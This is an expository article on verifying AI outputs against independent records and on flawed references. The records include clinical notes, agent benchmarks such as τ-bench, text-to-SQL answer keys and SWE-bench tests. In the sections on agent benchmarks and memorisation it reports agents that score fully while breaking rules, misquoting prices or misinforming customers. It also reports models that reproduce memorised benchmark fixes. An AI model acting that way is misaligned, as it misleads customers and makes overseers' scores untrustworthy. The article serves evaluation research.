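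In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (November 2026), Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua asked GPT-5.2 to write a program that would generate readings from a short circuit, then compared the output with a real experiment. Ohm's law relates voltage $V$, current $I$ and resistance $R$ by $V = IR$, so they looked at the gap between the listed resistance and $V/I$. In the real data, this gap was typically about 0.006 ohms. In the generated data, it was about 0.00000000000000005 ohms, roughly the rounding error a computer makes when it divides two numbers, because the program had calculated resistance by dividing voltage by current.

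The test is therefore good at exposing one careless way of inventing data, but less reliable as proof of fraud, because honest researchers often calculate resistance from the other two readings too, which produces the same perfect fit. A realistic gap doesn't prove that anyone did the experiment either, because a program could pass the test by adding separate random errors to all three columns.

A second mistake was harder to find without the real experiment, because the generated readings were plausible but in the wrong voltage range. When Kimuya and colleagues gave the model the full laboratory procedure, all the voltages it generated stayed below 0.3 volts. The real circuit contained diodes, whose current rises steeply with voltage, and also operated above 0.3 volts, where a straight-line version of Ohm's law no longer describes it.

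Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models can't produce valid data for truly new experiments, whatever the prompt. They tested only one model on one circuit, which is far too little to establish that. Their narrower finding, that the generated readings lacked the errors of real instruments, is much better supported.

### Laws and limits from past experience

Some limits follow from laws with no known exceptions at the scale in question, such as the conservation of water in a tank, while others only summarise past observations. In June 2021, the Canadian village of Lytton reached 49.6°C, 4.6°C above the country's previous record. A filter that rejected anything more than 3°C above the record would have discarded this correct reading and any correct forecast of it.

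Many practical limits rest partly on physical law and partly on experience. Two atoms can't occupy the same space, but the distance at which PoseBusters reports a collision is based on ordinary contacts, so a bond to a metal ion can trigger it. The radiation network keeps two sets of limits to deal with this problem. With the Sun 60° from overhead, it treats total sunlight above 989 watts per square metre as physically impossible and anything above 761 as extremely rare. A reading of 800 gets a warning, and someone can check for broken clouds before deciding whether to keep it.

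NASA's software flagged satellite readings of ozone below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, because nobody had reliably measured less. It kept the flagged readings. In the best-known story about such limits, the software threw away the low readings over Antarctica as errors, and NASA missed the ozone hole until British scientists found it from the ground. The story is partly true, since Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey did publish first, in May 1985.

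According to Richard McPeters of NASA's ozone team, the team noticed a sudden increase in low values in 1984, while working on data from October 1983. It checked them against the records of the ground station at the South Pole, which showed about 300 units but later turned out to be wrong. The team nevertheless decided that the satellite readings were real, and it had already submitted a conference paper when the British article appeared. Because NASA had kept the low readings, its scientists could use them in 1986 to map springtime ozone loss back to 1979.

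## Records already held by other systems

A false claim that a patient had a fever on Tuesday is physically possible, so physical limits can't rule it out. The best anchor for facts like this is often a record that someone made for another purpose, such as the notes nurses write to treat patients or the bookings airlines log to run flights. A checker can compare generated text with such a system of record, or use the same record to check an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools such as a booking system.

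### From a hospital summary to single claims

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-stage system that checks summaries of hospital stays against the patient's own notes. In its example, a language model had summarised the stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct.

1. **Split the summary.** A language model rewrites it as short sentences that each make one claim. One claim was that doctors had intubated the patient (put in a breathing tube) because of worsening septic shock.
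2. **Split the record.** The same model turns the patient's other notes into similar short statements, and the software stores each with its date and the type of note it came from.
3. **Retrieve.** For each claim, the software finds up to 50 statements that are closest to it in meaning or wording.
4. **Judge.** The model labels the claim Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed, and gives a reason. According to the notes, doctors had intubated the man for a procedure, so the label was Not Supported.

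Supported and Not Addressed match the verdicts "supported" and "not covered" in the five-step check. Not Supported is broader than "contradicted" because it also includes claims the notes only partly support. In the example, 27 of the 30 claims were Supported, two were Not Supported, and one, that the man had been vomiting, was Not Addressed.

The first stage, splitting text into separate claims, can itself create errors. One AI-written summary listed several tests and findings in a single sentence, from which the model extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *FactEHR*, treat splitting as a step that needs its own evaluation. They found that some models produced up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others.

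### How VeriFact compares with clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested the system on 100 patients from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two summaries, one by a clinician and one by Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers split both into single claims and, separately, into whole sentences, which gave 13,290 items. (The final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070.) Three clinicians labelled each item using the patient's notes, and their majority vote became the reference. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. At that rate, one person would need over an hour to check a 30-claim summary.

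VeriFact agreed with the reference on up to 92.7% of items, while two clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time. Chung and colleagues take this to suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task. But the first figure is for sentences and the second for single claims. The first also compares VeriFact with a majority vote, while the second compares two individuals. When two clinicians outvote a third, two of the three pairs disagree, but only one of the three clinicians differs from the majority. A clinician therefore differs from the majority about half as often as from a colleague, which allows a fairer comparison:

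| Items | Two clinicians agree | Clinician agrees with majority (estimate) | VeriFact agrees with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, single claims | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% |
| AI-written, sentences | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% |
| Human-written, single claims | 73.3% | 87% | 64.9% |
| Human-written, sentences | 66.6% | 83% | 66.8% |

The estimates somewhat overstate the clinicians' performance, because each clinician's own vote counts towards the majority. VeriFact's figures are also overstated, since each is the best of 72 combinations of settings. In this comparison, VeriFact roughly equals a clinician on AI-written sentences and does worse on everything else. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that the version published in *NEJM AI* reached 93.2%, and again compares this with the clinicians' 88.5%.

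VeriFact was worst at distinguishing Not Supported from Not Addressed, and it assigned Not Supported too often. Merging the two labels raised its best agreement on human-written text to 79.2% for single claims and 78.5% for sentences. The distinction matters because a contradicted claim needs correcting, while an unmentioned one may be new information or an invention. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, a study of AI-written consent forms, identifies the main risk as plausible inferences presented as established facts about the patient.

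Clinicians also found these labels hard to assign. Among single claims from AI-written summaries that at least one clinician had labelled Not Supported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. When a panel of three splits two to one, one of its three pairs agrees, which is 33%, so most of these claims split the panel. The reference labels are therefore least certain for the claims that are most important to catch.

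### Key facts chosen by clinicians

VeriFact starts from the summary, so it can't find facts that the summary leaves out. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of facts that the summary should contain, so it can find omissions, much as the bookkeeper in the March example used the supplier's statement to find the missing cleaning bill.

For each of 30 Stanford patients, senior doctors read the original discharge summary and chose three key facts, such as a new diagnosis or a follow-up appointment. Ten language models read each AI-written summary and voted on whether it contained each fact and whether anything in it contradicted that fact. In one case, they flagged a summary that described a switch from one blood thinner to another as if the patient were starting treatment for the first time.

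To test the vote, seven doctors judged 60 of the summaries, half written with OpenAI's GPT-4o and half with DeepSeek-R1. Grolleau and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0% for chance agreement and 100% for perfect agreement. On the GPT-4o summaries, kappa was 81% between the models' vote and the doctors' majority, and averaged 67% between each doctor and the majority of the other six.

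On the DeepSeek-R1 summaries, the vote scored 75%, 2 points above a single doctor, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from 11 points below to 15 above. The researchers had decided in advance to count the vote as no worse than a doctor if it scored at most 10 points lower. They report passing this test with P < 0.001, but the interval extends past the 10-point limit, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

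MedFactEval catches only omissions of the three chosen facts, and the models don't check the rest of the summary against the notes. The choice of facts may not be fully independent, because doctors could start from suggestions by models such as GPT-4o, which also wrote some of the summaries. If a doctor relied on the suggestions, a fact that GPT-4o tends to overlook could be missing from both the list and the summary.

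### Comparing the final state of a database

An agent's actions often leave a trace that software can check exactly. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer-service agents for a fictional shop and a fictional airline. In one task, a customer played by a language model wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but the shop's rules allow only the return or the exchange. She prefers whichever saves her more money and wants to know both amounts.

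The benchmark's authors wrote down the correct change to the database, which is to return the bottle to the card she paid with. The agent talks to the customer and uses the shop's software, and at the end a program compares the database with the state that this change should have produced. The score is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the two databases are identical and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required text, here "54.04" and "41.64". Otherwise each is 0. The wording of the conversation can vary freely, and no model takes part in the scoring.

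The program has to read the database before the agent's result is overwritten. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring code resets the database, replays the reference solution and never restores the agent's result. The first score is unaffected because the code saves that result before the reset. But a separate program that scores the session afterwards will read the state left by the reference solution and compare the reference with itself.

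### What a matching end state can hide

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may get a full score without succeeding. For example, it could return the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's rules but leaves the database the same as if it had asked.

Harmful intermediate steps can also go unnoticed. Looking up a record doesn't change it, so an agent that read another customer's address would get the same score. So would an agent that changed a delivery address by mistake and then changed it back. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that the end state doesn't measure efficiency or the quality of the conversation, but still scores agents on it alone, partly to match how others report results. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), another benchmark, ToolSandbox, also tests for required intermediate steps and forbidden events.

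*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, got full marks on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 48 of them (83%), the agent broke at least one procedural rule. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because the most common violation across all runs was sending the customer a message and using a tool in the same turn.

False statements to the customer are more serious. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reviewed 63 full-score airline runs by Mistral-Large-3 that a model judge had flagged, and confirmed violations in 60. In one, the agent told a gold-status customer that one bag was free when the policy allowed at least three. In another, the customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209. The final database matched the goal, so presumably $209 was the correct price and the agent had misquoted it. τ-bench's text check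 is too simple to catch such errors. In the water-bottle task, an agent that swapped the two savings would still pass, because both numbers would appear in its messages.

A good result can also fail the comparison. If a customer doesn't specify a payment method, a refund to either of two cards may be acceptable, but only one will match the expected end state. Yao and colleagues avoided this by rewriting each task until only one outcome was possible, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to find ambiguities. Real customers are less precise, so a company testing an agent on real requests would need to accept several end states or check only the conditions that matter.

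### Checking an action before it runs

For a live request, nobody has written down the correct end state, and a check after the fact may come too late to stop a refund. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, June 2026) instead checks each action just before it runs. Its "ledger" is a list of facts retrieved during the conversation, not a set of accounts.

When the agent looks up a booking, the software copies the result into the ledger under a fixed label and shows the ledger to the model at every turn. Only successful lookups update the ledger. After changing a booking, the agent must look it up again before the ledger shows the change, so a change is never recorded just because the agent attempted it.

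If the agent then proposes an action that would change the database, a program checks it against 28 rules that the researchers wrote as code. For example, an order must belong to the customer, and a refund must go to a payment method on record. The program can allow the action, send it back with the rule it broke, or block it.

In one test, a simulated customer demanded a refund for a basic economy ticket. The airline allowed cancellation only if the ticket was business class, the customer had booked it within the past 24 hours, the customer had travel insurance, or the airline had cancelled a flight. The agent looked up the booking and tried to cancel it. The ledger showed none of the four conditions held, so the program blocked the cancellation. The customer objected, but the agent kept to the policy and passed the case to a supervisor. The agent got full marks because the database was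 unchanged, which was the correct end state.

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without and with LedgerAgent in two of the four areas tested.

| Model | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.5% → 70.6% | 90.8% → 76.5% |
| GLM-5 | 61.0% → 67.1% | 80.3% → 75.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 33.6% → 58.1% | 81.8% → 74.8% |

Averaged over all four areas, the success rate rose by 3.4 to 7.3 percentage points, but in telecom it fell for all three models, possibly because the customer can also change the shared data in those tasks, so a ledger entry may be out of date by the time the agent acts. The gains don't all come from blocking bad actions. In telehealth, the researchers wrote no rules, so the agent only saw the ledger, and all three models still improved, though that test had just 20 tasks.

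The check can catch an action that breaks a rule, but not one that follows every rule and still isn't what the customer wanted. It also can't detect when the agent fails to propose a needed action. These missing actions made up 70.3% of the remaining failures, often because the agent gave up and transferred the customer to a person.

### The right person, item and date

A rule that an order must belong to the customer prevents the agent from acting on someone else's order. But if the customer has two delivered orders and says "send that one back", the agent may choose the wrong one and still pass every rule. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), who study how agents recover from misunderstandings, include unclear words like "that" among the errors that lead an agent to the wrong item. The record doesn't show which order she meant, so the agent has to ask. The ledger also contains only what the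 agent looked up, so the model has some influence over the evidence used to check it.

Outdated records can also mislead a checker. If a patient stopped taking a blood thinner on Wednesday but a summary written on Friday lists it as a current medicine, Monday's note appears to support the claim. The checker needs the latest entry before Friday. VeriFact's search can retrieve an old note that clinicians have since corrected, and the judge will treat it as true. Limiting the search to the current hospital stay lowered the best agreement on AI-written single claims from 88.8% to 83.9%, presumably because it also removed useful history.

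An agent that trusts a stale or damaged entry may fail without any visible error. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) corrupted the stored status of bookings an agent had to make. At the lower of two corruption rates, the agent missed 22 bookings. In 11 cases it accepted a false notice that the booking was already done, and in five it accepted a false notice that the booking was blocked. The gate refused an attempted booking in only six cases.

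Two people can also use different terms for the same thing. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a doctor checked a model's verdicts on 200 diagnoses and agreed with 96.5%. Most disagreements were about how specific a diagnosis had to be, such as whether "possible lung infection or tumor progression" counts as a match for "pneumonia". In an emergency department, the vaguer diagnosis may be enough to start treatment, so the checker should decide before seeing the results how exact a match must be.

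### Silence in the record

If the notes don't mention vomiting, the patient may still have vomited. How much silence counts against a claim depends on how complete the record is. Let $p$ be the probability that the claim is true before the check, and $m$ the probability that the record would mention the event if it had happened. If the record never mentions events that didn't happen, then after a search finds nothing, the probability is

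$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose 90% of a model's claims are true. If nurses write down half of all vomiting episodes, a claimed episode that isn't in their notes is still 82% likely to have happened. If a hospital's dispensing system records 99% of doses, a claimed dose that isn't in the system is only 8% likely to have been given. An airline's booking system is even more complete, because a booking generally doesn't exist unless it's in the system.

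The notes in Chung and colleagues' test came mainly from intensive care and left out notes from ordinary wards and outpatient visits. The clinicians who wrote the original summaries had read those other notes and spoken to colleagues, so some of their true statements had no support in the test's records. This helps explain why the human-written summaries had so many Not Addressed claims.

A search can also miss an entry that exists. VeriFact's agreement on AI-written single claims was at most 70.9% when it retrieved five statements per claim, compared with 88.8% when it retrieved 50. A checker that returns "not covered" should therefore list what it searched, so that someone can look further.

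LedgerAgent sends an action back if a rule requires evidence that isn't in the ledger. Otherwise, it doesn't treat missing information as a violation.

### When a model makes the comparison

In Chung and colleagues' main test, hospital staff wrote the notes years before Llama 3.1 existed, so the notes are independent of the model and can serve as an anchor. Newer records may contain AI-written text. The comparison still depended on Llama, which wrote the summaries, split them into claims, extracted statements from the notes and judged whether the two matched. Llama might misread "rule out heart attack", an instruction to test for one, as a diagnosis. It could then put a heart attack in the summary, extract the same false statement from the notes and judge that they match.

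The judge's verdict can also depend on how the software presents the evidence. One claim was that a patient's altered mental state came from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. The notes confirmed that he had taken the wrong drug, but his doctors attributed his condition to an infection. The judge labelled the claim Not Supported when the retrieved statements were ranked by relevance, but Supported when the same statements were in date order. For the second verdict, it cited the note about the wrong drug, although that note didn't link the drug to his condition.

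Judging a medical claim also takes knowledge that isn't in the notes, and this knowledge can be wrong. One worked example in the judge's instructions calls a long-term blood-sugar reading of 6.8% normal, although doctors use 6.5% as the threshold for diabetes. Its verdict, that this reading doesn't show poorly controlled diabetes, is still reasonable.

A high agreement rate may not reveal such problems. If 90% of the claims in a set of summaries are supported, a judge that approves everything will agree with clinicians 90% of the time and catch no errors. A better test is how often the judge approves claims that clinicians reject.

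Ordinary code can do part of the comparison, as in τ-bench. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to medical claims. To check whether a patient received a vasodilator, a drug that widens blood vessels, the system translates the claim into standard medical terms, and a language model writes a database query. The database then finds nitroprusside in the patient's medication list, and a separate table of medical knowledge identifies it as a vasodilator. The model can still write the wrong query, but a person can read and rerun it. The method works best for facts in structured tables and is harder to apply to free-text notes.

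Using a different model as the judge may help somewhat, though models from different developers still share many errors. For the final version of VeriFact, Chung and colleagues also tested judges from the Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The two DeepSeek judges were versions of Llama trained on DeepSeek's outputs, so they were less independent of the model that wrote the text than their name suggests.

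People can measure the remaining dependence by checking a sample of verdicts, including approvals, without knowing who wrote the text. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a doctor did this for 37 patients, each with one diagnosis from an AI system and one from a person. The model judge showed no sign of favouring either source, but with so few patients and disagreements, the test could have missed a moderate bias.

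## When the reference itself is wrong

A record made without any model can still be wrong. Clerks mistype amounts, nurses write in the wrong patient's file, and experts make mistakes in answer keys. A check against such a reference rejects some correct outputs and accepts some wrong ones, so the pass rate is not the model's accuracy.

### Correcting the score of a faulty check

Let $a$ be the share of outputs that are really correct. Suppose the check accepts a correct output with probability $s$ and rejects a wrong one with probability $t$. The share it accepts is

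$$q = sa + (1-t)(1-a),$$

where the first term covers correct outputs that pass and the second covers wrong outputs that slip through. Solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{q+t-1}{s+t-1}.$$

Suppose a team checks 1,000 answers and 730 pass. The team knows from an earlier trial that $s = 0.90$ and $t = 0.95$. True accuracy is then 0.68 ÷ 0.85, or 80%. Of the 800 correct answers, 720 passed and 80 failed, and 10 of the 200 wrong answers passed. The formula corrects the total but doesn't show which 80 of the 270 rejected answers were right.

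As models improve, faulty references cause a larger share of their apparent failures. The same check would reject 117 of 1,000 answers from a model that is right 98% of the time, and 98 of those 117 would be correct. An audit of the tasks that the best models still fail will therefore find many faulty references, even if faults are uncommon in the whole set.

Epidemiologists know this formula as the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It requires someone to have measured $s$ and $t$ against a better standard, on outputs like those being scored. If the trial used easy questions and the score comes from hard ones, the estimated accuracy will be off. A result above 100% is a sign of this mismatch. With the numbers above, a pass rate of 93% would imply an accuracy of about 104%.

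The check also has to distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones reasonably well. If $s + t = 1$, both pass equally often, and the score contains no information about accuracy. Close to that point, small errors in $q$ produce large errors in $a$. With $s = t = 0.6$, for example, the formula divides by 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in $q$ becomes five points in $a$.

Finally, a team that uses one pair of values for $s$ and $t$ to compare several models assumes that those values hold for every model. That assumption fails if one model tends to repeat the reference's mistakes or has memorised the answers.

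### Answer keys for database questions

Some of the highest measured error rates come from text-to-SQL benchmarks, in which a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A program runs the model's query and one written by human annotators, and the model scores a point if the results match.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues audited two text-to-SQL benchmarks in January 2026 for *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. An AI agent first tested each reference query against the database and reported suspected errors. Human SQL experts reviewed every report, then looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 examples with public answers in Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%).

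Many of the mistakes are simple. One question asks about the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a spot in the Persian Gulf. The annotators swapped the two numbers, so their query searches north-western Ukraine. Another question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the annotators used a "K-12" column, which includes kindergarten.

This count of errors includes flawed questions as well as wrong answers. In 78 of the 263 BIRD examples, the question was ambiguous or didn't specify the form of the answer, sometimes alongside other faults. Differences in what counts as an error help explain why audits of BIRD report error rates from 7% to over 50%.

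Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, provide a second estimate, and use the score correction to get it. Two PhD students each reviewed 200 random examples from BIRD's full development set, with professors settling disagreements, and found errors in 68 (34%). The researchers also built software that has four language models write their own queries and looks for signs that the reference is wrong. On a version of BIRD that its maintainers had repaired in November 2025, the software flagged 37.2% of 1,534 examples. On the 200 hand-checked examples from that version, it caught 86% of the errors and wrongly flagged 9% of the good references. Here the software is the check and a faulty reference is what it should "accept", so $s = 0.86$ and $t = 0.91$:

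$$\frac{0.372 + 0.91 - 1}{0.86 + 0.91 - 1} \approx 0.37.$$

The missed errors and false flags almost cancel, but the hand-checked sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 43%. The maintainers' repair had left 47 of the 68 errors from the original sample unchanged.

### How corrections changed the ranking

To test whether such errors affect rankings, Jin and colleagues took 100 random BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that needed it, and reran 16 text-to-SQL agents. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. Some agents moved by nine places, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order. Each question is worth a full point in a test this small, so a swap between neighbouring agents means little, but CHESS's 19-point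 gain is much larger than that.

The ranking changed in the new test because the agents gained and lost points on different questions. On two questions, the annotators had forgotten DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that removes duplicates, and so had counted some items twice. CHESS included the keyword and was marked wrong on both. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, left it out and was marked right on both. The corrected key reversed all four results. Applying the correction formula to all 16 scores could not have changed their order, because it raises or lowers every score by the same rule.

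A wrong query can also earn a point by luck. One BIRD question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The annotators' query sorted lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00". This mistake made no difference as long as every lap took less than ten minutes. Jin and colleagues added an invented 11-minute lap to the database so that a query with this fault would fail, and made similar changes for five other questions. These changes raise $t$ in the formula.

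Zhou and colleagues calculate that with 37% of the references wrong, a gap of less than about five points between two systems on BIRD's development set could be due to those errors. By that standard, the top system isn't reliably better than any of the next 20. This is a cautious bound, since it assumes each correction moves two systems as far apart as possible, whereas similar systems would often gain or lose the same point.

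### Hidden tests that reject working code

Software tests depend on human judgment, as an annotator's query does, because someone has to decide what a program must do to pass. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from public software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a problem, and hidden tests decide whether its fix works. Most of these tests come from the developers' original fix. The developers wrote them to confirm that fix, so the tests may reject other fixes that work.

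OpenAI had three software engineers review each task in SWE-bench Verified before releasing the benchmark in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

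The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that enforced a detail of the original fix. In one task, about a tool that draws diagrams of a program, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, so a working fix that uses a different name crashes the tests. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

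The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model found hard, where flaws should be concentrated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) converts it to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. That is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) examined all 500 tasks in November 2026. They gave two language models from different developers each task's description and tests, asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and flagged the task if both models answered no. This method flagged 89% of tasks that earlier human audits had found too strict, 4% of tasks known to be fine, and 23% of the full set. The top 30 coding systems solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others.

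A low success rate could mean that the flagged tasks are harder. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 fixes that had failed the originals, and 61% passed. Some of those passing fixes are probably wrong, since loosening a test can also let bad fixes through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed fixes passed. If all the newly passing fixes were correct, the top 30 systems' scores would rise by up to 12 points.

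### Why a flawed test rewards memory

A model that has seen the original fix knows which unstated details the tests require. Suppose two models each write a working fix for 80% of tasks, and one task in five has a test that demands an unstated name. The first model guesses the name 10% of the time, and the second remembers it 70% of the time. If no wrong fixes pass, the first scores

$$0.80 \times (0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.10) = 65.6\%,$$

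and the second scores

$$0.80 \times (0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.70) = 75.2\%.$$

The two models are equally good at fixing software, but the second scores almost ten points higher. The score correction would remove this gap only if someone had measured $s$ separately for each model and found 0.82 for the first and 0.94 for the second.

OpenAI saw something like this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a version of the Django web framework had introduced this parameter. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of some original fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced that task's description and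 exact fix.

It is harder to establish how much memorisation adds to a particular score. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a finding that models could name the file to be changed up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, compared with up to 53% on tasks from elsewhere. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) notes that clearer descriptions could also explain the difference, since reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly for clarity. Its own audit found many tasks that a model could have seen but fewer confirmed cases of leakage. The recited fixes prove that models memorised some tasks, but not that memorisation explains most of their success.

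### Four audits of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with 731 public tasks, but it withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, identified 249 as broken. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% of the set.

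Other reviews reached different totals. A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports an independent audit of the whole set. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed every task for a revised edition in October 2026.

| Audit | What it counted | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | Tasks that nobody could solve from the description and code | 15–24% |
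| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 27% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that require unstated details | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or removed for any reason | 66% |

More than half of those 480 tasks had problems in the grading setup, such as a script that ran thousands of unrelated tests, which helps explain why the last figure is so far from the others. Excluding these and a few miscellaneous changes leaves 212 tasks, or 29%, with instructions or tests that were wrong, incomplete or too revealing. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two audits may not have flagged the same tasks.

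Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of SWE-bench Pro tasks as flawed. In testing, the judges caught 78% of the known flawed tasks from Pro and wrongly flagged 4% of sound tasks. Correcting for these error rates raises the estimate to 42%. This correction can easily mislead, because the sound tasks all came from SWE-bench Verified, where descriptions are shorter, and were clear-cut cases that nearly every system could solve. If the judges raise more false alarms on Pro, the true share could be well below 42%.

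Dan and colleagues repaired instructions but never changed a test to match one, and they removed tasks whose tests were at fault. In one task, the instruction was to fall back to the name of an application's folder. Two systems reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample", so the team added the missing rule to the instruction. After each edit, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a fix from the new text, and the team kept the edit only if that fix passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain.

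### Wirecard's missing cash

The mistakes so far were accidents. Someone who falsifies a record chooses which entries to change and tries to make the usual checks succeed.

In June 2020, the German payments company Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion in its accounts, about a quarter of its total assets, probably didn't exist. According to its books, the cash was in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines and came from payments that partner firms had processed, mostly in Asia. When Wirecard's auditor, EY, asked the banks to confirm the balances for the 2019 accounts, both replied that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents showing the balances were fake. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days. In 2022, a Munich court declared its accounts for 2017 and 2018 void.

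The books had balanced for years because an invented sale can add the same amount to revenue and cash. Checking the cash account against a bank statement won't expose the invented sale if the statement is also false.

Before the money supposedly moved to the Philippines, Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion of it at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that EY had not asked OCBC between 2016 and 2018 to confirm this. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from the trustee who supposedly managed the money. Although the trustee was formally an outside party, Wirecard had made the appointment and could influence what EY received. EY could have bypassed both Wirecard and the trustee by asking the bank directly, in a letter sent to an address that EY had found independently.

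If an analyst in 2019 had checked a model's summary against Wirecard's published accounts, a sentence that repeated the false cash balance would have passed, and one that described the cash as doubtful would have lost a point. The score correction couldn't have fixed this, because an analyst might have measured $s$ and $t$ on a sample of ordinary entries, such as rent and salaries, and found almost no errors when the false entries were elsewhere.

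### Errors in medical records

Most errors in medical records are unintentional, but they can spread. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) cites a survey of more than 22,000 patients with electronic records. Of these, 21% reported a mistake in their notes, and 42% of that group (about 9% of all respondents) thought it was serious. These are patients' own judgments. A patient may dispute a correct diagnosis or overlook a wrong one, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

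They also cite a study of outpatient notes in which about 70% of the text came from templates or earlier notes. Copying makes an error look better supported than it is. Suppose a doctor wrongly records a penicillin allergy and colleagues copy it into 12 later notes. A system such as VeriFact could then find 13 statements supporting the allergy, all from one mistake. A checker should trace the statement to its first appearance and look for other evidence, such as an allergy test.

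### AI-written notes as the next reference

Hospitals increasingly use language models to draft notes, so a record used to check a model may contain text from the same model. Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, distinguish three ways a draft can damage the record: adding an unsupported claim, leaving out something important, or passing on an existing error. They note that people copied errors before AI, but that AI can spread them faster.

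Omissions are easy to overlook. In their invented example, a woman who takes contraceptive pills develops a blood clot in her lung after a long flight. An AI-written note records only the diagnosis and the start of treatment. Nothing in the note is false, but the next doctor won't learn from it what may have caused the clot. If a later summary correctly mentions the flight, a checker that has only this note will label the claim "not covered".

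The first concern has some empirical support. Smith and Judeh cite a comparison in which discharge summaries written by language models contained more errors than those written by physicians. They acknowledge that the effect on later models that learn from such notes is much less certain.

*Clinical Model Autophagy* (Shih, 2026) makes the strongest version of this argument. In computer experiments, models that repeatedly train on other models' output lose the rare cases in the original data. Shih argues that the same could happen to medical models, which might start to describe unusual diseases as normal findings. In a thought experiment, a model copies the correct measurement of a suspicious spot from a cancer scan but describes the spot as harmless activity. Shih says this is speculative and nobody has observed it at scale. The experiments may not predict what will happen in hospitals,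 which keep years of older notes and add laboratory results and scans that don't come from language models.

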